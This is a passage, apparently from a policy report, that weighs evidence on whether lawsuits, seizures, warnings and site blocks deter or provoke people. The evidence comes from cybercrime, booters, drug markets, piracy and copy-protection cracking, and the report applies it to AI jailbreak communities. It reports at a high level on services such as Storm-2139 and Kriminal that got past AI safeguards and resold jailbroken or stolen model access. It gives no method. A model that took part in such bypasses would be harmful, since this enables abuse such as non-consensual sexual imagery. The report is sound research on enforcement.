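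A sudden policy change would allow a fairer test. If a popular chatbot stopped writing sexual fiction, researchers could compare downloads of uncensored models with downloads of ordinary models of the same size over the next few weeks. A rise in both would suggest growing interest in running models at home, while a rise in only the uncensored ones would be good evidence that the restriction had led people to seek them out.

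## Lawsuits, arrests and warnings against hackers and sellers

Unlike hosting sites, which can delete a model or close an account, courts can fine people or send them to prison. So far, courts have mostly dealt with sellers of illicit services rather than hobbyists who share things for free. Few of those cases involve AI, and no one has measured their effects well. Better evidence comes from experiments on computer intruders and from studies of two older online markets, one for denial-of-service attacks and one for illegal drugs.

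### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, they belonged to Storm-2139, the company's name for a network that got into customers' accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access. Buyers often used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

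The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public in January 2025. The next month Microsoft named four defendants, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Claims Journal (2025). It withheld the names of two people in the US to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations.

Members of channels that Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the ten were and what might happen to them. Some published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs. The lawyers also received emails, several apparently from members who wanted to blame one another. One email claimed that a service reselling the stolen access had over 3,500 users.

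Microsoft regards this reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The members were clearly worried, but they could blame an associate to reduce their own penalty without giving up the business. Publishing the lawyers' details looks more like Sherman's defiance, because the lawsuit provoked a new harmful act. The lawsuit may well have frightened some members and angered others. Microsoft gave no figures for how many people stopped or how much access they sold before and after the seizure.

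Other people still sell such access. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and posted in August 2026. The data included thousands of working logins for technology and AI companies. There might have been more sellers without Microsoft's lawsuit, but suing ten people does little to reduce the supply of stolen accounts.

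### WormGPT and Kriminal

WormGPT, a chatbot that its makers advertised to criminals, closed in August 2023 without a lawsuit. The journalist Brian Krebs had identified its developer, and the sellers blamed the publicity for the closure. This looks like deterrence, because losing anonymity makes a later arrest more likely. But the name was well known and others could still use it. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two services called WormGPT, one running on xAI's Grok and the other on an open-weight model from Mistral.

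A newer service, Kriminal, claimed to have built its own AI model for criminals, but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that it was reselling Grok, from $12.99 a month. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), Kriminal operated on the ordinary web, where Google could index it, so its owners apparently didn't expect to be arrested, despite the earlier cases.

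Kriminal's popularity is uncertain. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* quotes the service's own figures of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. That is about eight messages per user, so either most people barely used it or the figures are unreliable.

The security company Rapid7 describes many criminal AI services as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, so one that disappears after a crackdown might have disappeared anyway. The developer of a commercial model can also cut off a service that resells it, without identifying anyone.

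### Warnings on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments designed to isolate the effect of a threat, using decoy computers put online for hackers to break into. After a break-in, some computers displayed a warning and others displayed nothing. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

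The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or break in less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which people limit or change what they do to avoid punishment but don't give it up. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker for computers with fast connections, perhaps because these were more useful to an attacker.

Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a message about surveillance in a second randomised trial (*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, 2015). The message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits and on later visits, according to a summary by Howell, Maimon and colleagues (*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, 2017).

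Warnings may work better on some intruders than others. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a warning made intruders with limited privileges less likely to enter commands for exploring the computer or changing access to its files. It had no such effect on those with administrator rights, who can control the whole machine. This fits the idea that threats deter novices more than experts, but an intruder may get administrator rights by a lucky password guess rather than skill. The difference between the two groups is also less convincing because the warning had no significant effect on intruders as a whole.

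Some evidence also suggests that legal threats provoke people. In a 2014 dissertation, Hattie Jones used 295 decoys at a Chinese university to compare a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat. Howell and colleagues report that intruders typed fewer commands after the moral appeal and more after either threat.

Howell and colleagues used the same data to test whether warnings made intruders check sooner for signs that somebody was watching. They made 36 comparisons with intruders who saw no warning. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would typically produce about two. Intruders typed at least one command in 478 of the 1,548 break-ins:

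| Message | Break-ins with commands |
|---|---|
| None | 132 |
| Moral appeal | 81 |
| Legal threat | 135 |
| Vague threat | 130 |

If the four groups of break-ins were about equal in size, the moral appeal discouraged some intruders from doing anything, while the legal threat barely changed how many went ahead. Any defiance therefore consisted of active intruders typing more. Some intruders may not have been able to read the messages, and others may have been automated programs, which warnings can't deter.

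AI companies could run a similar experiment by warning a random selection of users after a blocked request and comparing their later behavior with that of blocked users who got no warning. This would provide much better evidence of deterrence than the Storm-2139 or WormGPT cases do.

### Police action against booters

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and police believe many of the customers are minors. Gamers often use the attacks to knock opponents offline.

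Two studies have measured how police action affects the number of attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied larger waves of seizures in 2022 and 2023. Both used data from decoy servers that attackers try to exploit and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers.

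Both studies also used a regression model to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the police action, given the existing trend and the time of year. The model produces a coefficient β for each event, which converts to a percentage change:

change in attacks = (e^β − 1) × 100%

For the FBI operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, or about 32% fewer attacks than expected.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
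|---|---|---|
| October 2016: Hack Forums closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing over the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai attack network | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
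| December 2022: police seize 49 addresses | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 addresses | No clear change | None |

The figures up to 2018 call for some caution because Collier and colleagues first found unusual drops and then matched them to events in the news. There were many arrests and court cases in those years, so some matches may be coincidences. There was no comparable drop after the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, was sentenced in April 2017. The researchers conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and they suspect that other events contributed to the fall after the Mirai sentencing.

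The evidence for closures and seizures is stronger. The booters' own attack totals, available from late 2017, fell at the same times as attacks on the decoys. The effects also varied plausibly between countries. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell significantly in the US, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, where operators had less reason to fear extradition.

The longest drop in attacks followed a forum closure much like Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Hack Forums, a large site for amateur hackers, removed the section where people advertised and compared booters. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members and over 7,000 posts before it closed in 2018. Attacks apparently fell for three months because customers had lost a convenient place to find booters, even though the booters could keep operating.

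### Reprisals and search advertisements

The clearest sign of defiance came after the Webstresser seizure, when attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks while attacks worldwide fell. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Nobody identified the attackers, but it is hard to think of another reason why the Netherlands would stand out. The rise seriously harmed the people attacked, but it added much less to the worldwide total than the seizure removed. The Netherlands normally received about 2% of attacks, so the increase there was roughly 3% of the worldwide total.

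Warnings to potential customers had a longer effect than most arrests and cost less. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling young people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared the growth of attacks on British and American targets, using an index that started at 100 for both countries.

| | Growth rate during 2017 | Growth rate during the advertisements |
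|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 |

British growth stopped while American growth accelerated. The comparison assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country, which is reasonable if they are trying to beat other players nearby. British growth resumed within a few months of the last advertisement. Vu and colleagues note that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

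Collier and colleagues doubt that this was ordinary deterrence. They argue that many newcomers believed booters were harmless and effectively legal, and that the advertisements corrected this belief. Someone who hadn't yet bought an attack could decide not to start.

### Repeated seizures

In December 2022, police took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of them returned, half within 19 hours, but got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks still recovered within about six weeks, so judging the operation by visits to the seized businesses would have greatly overstated its success. New booters appeared, and the two largest existing ones, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns.

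After adjusting for trend and season, estimates of the fall in attacks range from 13% in the booters' own totals to 43% in one set of decoy servers. The seizures may have caused only part of this fall, because attacks also dropped significantly in two of the four datasets at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for a second time. All 11 returned, and the volume of attacks did not clearly change. The first wave of seizures had probably removed the operators who were easiest to discourage, leaving those who knew how to recover. Some had bought replacement web addresses in advance.

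The British police also ran fake booters that displayed warnings to people who registered. Some people on Hack Forums became more worried about arrest and less inclined to claim that booters were legal. Some operators gave up. One offered source code for sale, and another advertised for freelance programming work. The total number of attacks nevertheless soon recovered.

### Online drug markets

In November 2014, in a campaign called Operation Onymous, police in the US and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed several websites that sold illegal drugs. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) studied the campaign's effects on five large markets, three that police had closed and two that they had left open. They estimated sales from reviews, which buyers usually leave after a purchase.

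Sales fell for about two months, including on the two markets that stayed open, and then rose well above their earlier level. Only 6% of dealers who had worked exclusively on the closed markets appeared on the two open ones within four weeks, and 8% within 12 weeks. Some dealers may have returned under new names or moved to smaller markets. Even so, the drop on sites that police had not targeted suggests that the benefits of the closures temporarily spread to other markets. The data are patchy, with some weeks missing, so the researchers relied on broad trends rather than statistical tests.

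Fear of arrest was probably only part of the reason. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covered 39 markets and found 627 fewer sellers after Operation Onymous. It found an even larger drop, of 910, after Evolution closed in March 2015 because its administrators had disappeared with their customers' money. Losing a familiar marketplace can evidently drive sellers away even without a threat of punishment.

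In *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard found that trade on two large dark web markets rose after a US court sentenced Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the drug market Silk Road, to life in prison. Trade also rose after periods of heavy media coverage of police work. Ladegaard used ten months of daily sales data, which covered Ulbricht's conviction and sentencing. On the market Agora, daily sales to American customers rose from $40,000 to over $100,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Dark web drug sales doubled after Silk Road creator received life sentence*. Ladegaard told Boston College that the coverage had probably made more people aware that such markets existed.

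That would be a Streisand effect, but these markets were already growing quickly, and the sentencing was a single event. Evolution's closure about ten weeks earlier may also have sent customers to Agora. The results are good evidence that the life sentence did not make trade collapse, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase.

### Why the studies disagree

Operation Onymous closed working markets and showed that police could find the people running them. Ulbricht had been in custody since 2013, so his sentence closed no working market and gave other dealers little information about their own chance of arrest. It mainly showed how severe the punishment could be, and severity usually deters less than the certainty of punishment.

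The audience's prior knowledge also matters. Many potential booter customers thought the attacks were legal, so news of arrests or an official advertisement could change their minds. People who buy heroin already know it is illegal, so they mostly learn from a report about Silk Road that they can buy it online. The same kind of news story could therefore reduce demand in one market and increase it in another.

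The length of a study can also change its conclusion. Drug sales a month after Operation Onymous suggested it had worked, but by March 2015 there was more trade than before. According to Vu and colleagues' summary of *Like aspirin for arthritis*, some drug users discussing crackdowns on forums said they had moved to another site, while others said they had changed their habits or stopped. Because reactions vary so much, total sales depend heavily on when researchers measure them and how many newcomers have arrived by then.

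### From sellers to hobbyists

Sellers are probably easier to disrupt than people who share for free, because a business needs customers, payments and a reliable website. After PayPal acted against booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. A jailbreaker who posts prompts on Discord has no payments to lose. Many jailbreakers also enjoy what they do, whereas Collier and colleagues, in slides about their study, call maintaining a booter's servers tedious and low in status.

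But money can also make sellers harder to deter. The largest booters earned thousands of dollars a month, which could justify a risk that an unpaid hobbyist would not accept. Sigrid Jin, for example, removed Anthropic's leaked code from GitHub after considering the legal questions.

The closest evidence on people who share for free suggests that police crackdowns do little to deter them. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni describe an earlier study of groups that release pirated software, games and films, often for status rather than money. It found that large international police operations had no significant effect on the number of active groups or the number of files they released. Howell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that hackers who enjoy hacking for its own sake are harder to deter.

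The results for booter customers may apply better to the casual readers of a jailbreak forum, since both groups depend on other people's skill. About 75% of the internet addresses that visited the seized booters went to only one of them, so many customers may not have known where else to go. Search advertisements might also discourage people newly curious about jailbreaking. But Britain's advertisements could truthfully say that buying an attack was a crime, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot often breaks only the company's terms of service, and the threat of losing an account is much less frightening.

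*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that turning booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would itself be a success. That is reasonable when most of the harm comes from many small attacks, as it may with sexual deepfakes, but not when the main worry is a serious cyberattack by a few skilled people.

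## Piracy: measured effects of shutdowns, blocks and lawsuits

Economists have studied enforcement against pirated music and films much more closely than anyone has studied crackdowns on AI communities. They have better data, because record companies and film studios know what they sold each week, and market research firms pay thousands of people to let software log the websites they visit. Researchers can therefore compare people or countries that an enforcement action affected heavily with others that it barely affected.

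Many of these studies measure sales, which can change by a much larger percentage than copying does. Suppose people pirate 1,000 copies of an album and buy 100. If ten pirates buy the album instead, sales rise by 10% but copying falls by only 1%. Higher sales therefore show that enforcement changed some people's behaviour, but not that it greatly reduced copying.

### Lawsuits and warnings

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America began suing people it suspected of sharing music online. By December, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music had halved, according to Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* (2004), a phone survey of 1,358 people. A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said the lawsuits had made them do it less. But the survey may overstate the drop, because respondents who knew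 about the lawsuits had a good reason to say they had stopped even if they hadn't.

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, avoided this problem by observing what people did. They tracked 2,056 of the most active users of the file-sharing network Kazaa in 2003 and 2004. Sharing fell after the legal threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from lighter ones, but a great deal of music remained available.

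Frightening individuals is a poor way to remove anything popular, because a song, for example, stays available as long as one person shares it. If 50 people share a song and each independently has a 75% chance of quitting, the chance that all of them quit is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. At the same odds, a rare recording with three sharers would disappear 42% of the time.

The US music industry brought more than 30,000 lawsuits in five years, and both sides claimed victory, as Gain (2008) reported in *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation*. Even if there were only 10 million sharers, a sharer's average risk of being sued was about 0.06% a year. In Becker's terms, the industry relied on a severe penalty with a very low probability of being imposed.

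Sweden tried to raise the chance of file sharers being identified with a law that, from April 2009, let copyright owners request the personal details of suspects. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, estimate that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the next six months, using Norway and Finland as the comparison group. File sharing probably fell by more than 16%, since the traffic figure includes other internet use.

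The law's effects had almost disappeared after six months. *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), from the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, reports that only the rise in digital sales lasted. Adermon and Liang suspect that deterrence faded because court cases were few and slow.

The Swedish law is probably the clearest example of deterrence in research on piracy. It removed no files and closed no websites, but traffic fell the day it took effect. TorrentFreak says hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get around the law. Later traffic is harder to interpret because people who hide their identity use about as much bandwidth as people who have stopped worrying about the law, so the figures can't show how many did each.

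France's HADOPI law gave people two warnings for illegal file sharing before they faced a penalty, such as losing their internet connection. Danaher, Smith and colleagues, in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, found that awareness of the law raised French iTunes sales by 22% to 25%, compared with other European countries. TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French sales had pulled ahead faster before the law was introduced than in the two years afterwards.

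The objection is serious because it suggests that France and the comparison countries were already on different trends. But sales rose more in heavily pirated genres, which a general surge in French enthusiasm for iTunes would not obviously explain. The record labels supplied the data. In a 2012 draft, Danaher, Smith and colleagues disclose that the industry's international trade body paid Danaher to present the results, though they say they worked independently.

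### Closing kino.to

On 8 June 2011, German police closed kino.to, which received 79% of visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany. The site stored few films and mostly organised links to copies on other companies' servers. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used browsing records for all of 2011 from 20,000 people, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK.

After the closure, people who had used kino.to made 27% fewer visits to pirate sites than expected. If none had switched to another site, the fall would have been much closer to 79%. For Germany as a whole, the fall was only 4.5%. Piracy began to recover after about five weeks and had almost returned to its old level by the end of the year.

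People switched more readily if they already knew other pirate sites. About 43% of kino.to's users had visited such sites before the closure, and they increased their use of them more than the remaining 57% did. People who had used only kino.to increased their visits to cinema websites by 2.6%. Some of the difference between the two groups may reflect enthusiasm, since keen film pirates are more likely to know several sites.

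The study also contains one of the few direct measurements of a Streisand effect. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from articles that named other sites or said viewers faced no legal risk. Articles warning that streaming was illegal seemed to have the opposite effect, but that result was not statistically significant.

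The publicity did not make the closure backfire overall. The sample included only about 100 non-users who read the news, compared with roughly 845 former kino.to users, and the non-users had pirated much less to begin with. People who click on such articles may already have been unusually interested in free films. But the result shows that a news story's content can matter as much as its number of readers.

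Closing kino.to also made the original effect harder to repeat. In the following six months, an existing rival and a newcomer each took about a third of the market and 17 smaller sites shared the rest, so police would have had to close several sites at once.

### Closing Megaupload

Megaupload was a more important target because it stored the files, about 25 million gigabytes of them. When the US government seized its servers in January 2012, links to those files on many other websites stopped working.

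Megaupload's closure affected the whole world, so there was no untouched country to use for comparison. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) instead compared countries by how widely people had used the site. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain had visited it or its sister site, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. Digital film sales rose more after the closure in countries where use had been higher, as expected if the closure led people to pay for films. The paper estimates that digital film revenue across 12 countries was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would have been without the closure.

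Closing Megaupload affected cinemas differently. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not, using 308 films in 14 countries. Films that opened in many cinemas gained from the closure, while niche films lost revenue, perhaps because fewer pirates were recommending them to friends. The average effect was negative. The estimates are so imprecise that they provide some evidence about the direction of these effects but almost none about their size. The gain for wide releases, relative to mid-sized ones, could be anywhere from 47% to 843%.

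Neither study measured how much people still pirated. But the closure seems to have affected other sites too. Peukert and colleagues report that many competing file hosts shut down or limited their services. One of them, Fileserve, let people download only files they had uploaded themselves, which made it useless for piracy. Its owners probably acted out of fear, since they had seen police arrest Megaupload's founder and ran a similar business.

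### One blocked site or many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block pirate sites in three waves. These waves were an unusually good test of whether the breadth of enforcement matters. The blocks did not delete any content, and anyone could get around them with a VPN. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, measured what people did in the three months after each wave.

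| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Paid streaming by affected users |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Rose at other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell at file hosts but not at torrent sites | +8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell | +7% to +12% |

Since the blocks applied to nearly everybody, the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, their model is

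ln(visits) = usual level for that person + general trend + β × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

where the last term applies only after the block. For paid streaming in 2014, β was 0.0104. Somebody who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites therefore used paid services about 11% more than they otherwise would have.

People who visited pirate sites unusually often in one three-month period might well have visited less in the next even without a block. Heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling before the 2014 block, and Danaher and colleagues decline to estimate how much of the later fall it caused. The increase in paid streaming is more convincing evidence of an effect, because there was no such trend beforehand.

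The increase was also small in absolute terms, at about one extra streaming session per affected person every four to six months. But that adds up to roughly a million sessions a month across Britain, and the researchers estimate that the block brought paid services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers a month.

### The cost of finding a substitute

Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked by making pirated films harder to find. People who lose one site can switch to another they already know, but if they lose all their usual sites, they have to search for a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malware.

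This cost rises suddenly rather than gradually as a block gets broader. If someone knows m sites and a block covers a share b of all sites, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of their sites stays open is

1 − bᵐ

Someone who knows three sites has a 99.9% chance of keeping access to at least one when a tenth of all sites are blocked. The chance is still 88% when half are blocked, but falls to 27% when nine tenths are. Authorities that block a few sites and see no effect could wrongly conclude that blocking never works.

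Fear is another possible explanation, since a larger block might suggest that the authorities had become more serious about piracy. But frightened people should have avoided every kind of pirate site, and in 2013 visits to file hosts fell while visits to torrent sites did not. Some of the blocked sites had linked to films on those file hosts, so people had lost a way to find them. Danaher and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which moving pirate links lower in search results led more people to watch films legally, even though nobody had threatened them.

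The Dutch block of The Pirate Bay also suggests that blocking one site achieves little. *Baywatch*, by Leenheer, van der Ham and colleagues, combined a consumer survey with monitoring of BitTorrent file sharing. A few people said they had cut back or stopped, but the block had no effect on the percentage of the population that downloaded illegally. Joost Poort, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak (2014) that getting around the block took no more skill than downloading illegally. People could bookmark one of the site's many copies or use a different site.

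The British figures for 2012 suggest displacement may have been less complete than this implies. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. The extra visits replaced only about a tenth of those lost. The true share was probably higher, because lighter users were visiting such sites less at the time and the researchers may have missed some copies of The Pirate Bay. People can also download several films in one visit, so they may have visited pirate sites less often but watched as much, which would fit the Dutch result.

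Few people turned to VPNs. Among the same heavy users, visits to VPN sites rose from 0.6 to 1.7 a month. China's block of Instagram increased VPN use much more, probably because Instagram users wanted to reach their own friends and followers, whereas people looking for a film could find it on another site.

The main weakness of the British study is that it covers only three months. People may have found new sites after that, and many kino.to users found them sooner. Its authors' research centre also receives money from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they report that the association had no control over the work. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that his agreements with studios guarantee his right to publish whatever he finds. The article covers a 2024 paper in which he and his colleagues again found that blocking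 increased legal viewing.

### Something to buy instead

The legal market changed between the British blocks, as did the breadth of the blocking. Netflix had launched in the UK only four months before the block of The Pirate Bay in 2012, and by 2014 it was well established. Some of the people who moved to other torrent sites in 2012 might have subscribed if they had lost The Pirate Bay two years later. With only three blocks to compare, it is hard to say how much breadth and the rapidly improving legal market each contributed.

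Other results suggest that legal alternatives matter. When kino.to closed in 2011, Europeans could not yet subscribe to a service like Netflix, and Aguiar and colleagues found no overall rise in legal viewing. Sweden's law raised music sales, but *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), an earlier version of Adermon and Liang's study, reports no significant effect on sales of DVDs or cinema tickets. The penalty and the timing were the same for music and films, so the difference was probably due to what people could buy.

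Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, go further and argue that markets, rather than enforcement, reduce copyright infringement. But the two may work better together than either does alone. A person will choose the legal version if

L − price > V − c

where L is the value of the legal version, V the value of the pirated one, and c the cost of finding it, including any risk of punishment. A cheap service makes the left side larger, and a broad block makes the right side smaller. If the two sides are already close, even a modest block can persuade someone to pay.

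The same inequality suggests that piracy will increase if viewers need several subscriptions to watch what one used to offer. The higher price of legal viewing could cause that increase even if blocking still worked. To separate the effects of price and blocking, researchers would need to compare countries where prices rose by similar amounts but enforcement differed.

### From films to jailbreaks and model files

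Many jailbreakers want something that no company sells. With no legal version to switch to, they give up only when searching takes more effort than the thing is worth to them. A block that moves a film fan to Netflix may therefore not deter someone who wants working malware. Adult fiction and routine security work are exceptions, since a company could sell those. For people who jailbreak for the challenge, a new obstacle may be part of the attraction.

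Piracy enforcement also relies on people returning to pirate sites. A film fan wants something new every week and notices when a site disappears, but someone who has downloaded an uncensored model can use it for years without visiting the site again. Blocking that site could still discourage newcomers, and people who want a more capable model will eventually have to return. Jailbreak prompts are more like films, because developers keep patching them and users need new ones.

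The size of model files gives enforcers one advantage. Storing thousands of them is expensive, so the people who preserve deleted models depend on a few large hosts. CivArchive, the archive of Civitai's models, relies on Hugging Face. Closing CivArchive alone would resemble closing kino.to, because the files would survive and somebody could build another list of them. Removing the files from Hugging Face would be closer to the Megaupload shutdown.

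Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak looks most like the block of The Pirate Bay, since Discord and other places stayed open. Press coverage on the day of the ban also mentioned where users were going, and similar details led some people in Germany who read the news to pirate sites. If jailbreakers behave like film pirates, closing several of the main forums and servers together would reduce casual use much more than closing them one at a time.

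A film studio can count a crackdown as a success if a tenth of pirates start paying, even if the rest carry on. None of the piracy studies had to consider whether the few people who kept searching were the most dangerous.

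## Cracked copy protection: lawsuits, public defiance and decline

Somebody has to break the copy protection on a game or film before a pirate site can offer it. The few people who can do this compete to be first, much like the jailbreakers who attack a new AI model on the day it launches. Companies and police have pursued these crackers since the 1990s, and thousands of bystanders have sometimes taken the crackers' side.

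### Competing to be first

The warez scene, or the Scene, is a network of secretive groups that crack software, films and music and release them for free. In *Order in the Warez Scene*, Chandra used archives from 1989 to 2010 to examine text files that 432 PC game groups attached to their releases.

In a cracking group, one member obtains a legitimate copy of a game, sometimes before it goes on sale through a contact at a shop or software company, and others crack, test and package it. A group that releases a game second loses reputation, and the Scene removes the duplicate. If the first crack is faulty, a rival can publish a "proper" version but has to explain the fault. In 1996 five leading groups agreed on common rules and banned another group for releasing "nothing but fakes and betas". Scene groups also disapprove of selling cracks.

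The main reward is the respect of other groups. Eve (2021), in *Warez*, also argues that members compete for prestige rather than for money or free files. In Becker's formula, patching normally lowers the gain from breaking the rules, but Chandra found that stronger protection made cracking more attractive, because groups enjoyed the challenge and raced to crack it first. The groups wrote these files partly to impress one another, so they may have played down less flattering motives.

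Scene groups want a reputation among themselves, unlike jailbreakers such as Pliny, who want a public following. In a passage quoted in punctum books' *Out Now*, Eve notes that many Scene documents condemn spreading information to outsiders. Enforcement probably encouraged this secrecy. Early groups put contact details in their files, and Chandra found that almost all of them stopped as the legal risk grew. A ban like Reddit's would hardly affect a community that is already this secretive.

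### DeCSS

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The film industry sued dozens of people in California for posting it, and eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, in New York. In January 2000 the judge there ordered the magazine to stop offering the program. Corley complied but kept linking to other copies, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". By July his list had grown to nearly 500 sites.

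Other protesters printed the code on T-shirts, rewrote it as a haiku and encoded it in a prime number to argue that a program is a form of speech. But the judge banned the links too, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2001. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

Corley's list is good evidence of defiance, because he and others were responding directly to the lawsuit. But the protest copies probably made little difference to DVD piracy in the long run. The studios could not change the copy protection without making existing DVD players useless, so programmers could write better tools, and within a few years most people who copied DVDs were using those. Suppressing every copy of DeCSS would have achieved little once other programmers understood how the protection worked.

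### The AACS key and Digg

High-definition discs used a newer system, AACS, whose operators could replace a compromised key on future discs. In February 2007 a hobbyist published a 32-character key that worked on the films released up to then. Lawyers for the licensing body began sending takedown notices in April. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg deleted posts containing the key and suspended some of the people who posted them. Users responded by filling the front page with the key. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and published it himself.

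That afternoon, a Google search for the key had found 9,410 pages. The next morning it found nearly 300,000, and by the end of the week about 700,000. These are Google's estimates, but a rise of about 32-fold overnight is a clear backfire.

Very few of the people posting the key could have unlocked a disc with it, since that also required suitable software. Most posted it as a protest. The licensing body had already arranged to use a new key on discs due in late May, and a company that sold copying software could open those discs before they reached the shops. Later keys also leaked but drew far less public interest. The protest had little effect on what people could copy, which still depended on a few skilled crackers.

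Counting copies of a jailbreak could mislead in the same way. If a company demanded the removal of a prompt and 100,000 people reposted it, many of them would never try it, and the developer could block it the same day.

### Sony and George Hotz

In January 2011 George Hotz, famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, published a key that let people run their own software on Sony's PlayStation 3. Sony sued him about a week later. A court allowed the company to seek the internet addresses of visitors to his website, which gave many bystanders reason to feel threatened too.

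In early April the loose hacker collective Anonymous said it would retaliate, and its supporters knocked some of Sony's websites offline. On 11 April Sony and Hotz announced a settlement in which Hotz agreed not to hack Sony's products again. About a week later, intruders stole personal details from roughly 77 million PlayStation Network accounts. Sony shut down the network for more than three weeks and estimated the cost at 14 billion yen, then about $171 million.

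The attacks on Sony's websites were defiance, since Anonymous gave the lawsuit as the reason. It is much less certain that the theft was too. Sony told the US Congress that it had found a file named "Anonymous" on one of its servers, but anybody could have left it there. Anonymous denied responsibility, and nobody has publicly established who the intruders were. They may have been ordinary thieves who wanted the data. If they were avenging Hotz, the lawsuit harmed Sony far more than restraining one hacker could have helped it.

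Sony may also have provoked people earlier, in April 2010, when it removed a feature that let owners install Linux on consoles they had already bought. Some hackers said the PlayStation 3 had stayed secure for years because the feature gave them little reason to attack it. Brehm's theory of reactance would predict this response to the loss of an established freedom. But Hotz had already announced progress against the console that January, so the removal can't explain all of the effort.

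Hotz remained interested in locked devices after the settlement. In 2014 he released a tool that gave people full control of many Android phones. Sony had moved his attention to other companies' products, which is displacement, though for Sony it was also a success.

### youtube-dl

On 23 October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, and 17 copies of it at the request of the Recording Industry Association of America. People quickly uploaded many more copies, and somebody attached the code to GitHub's public archive of takedown notices.

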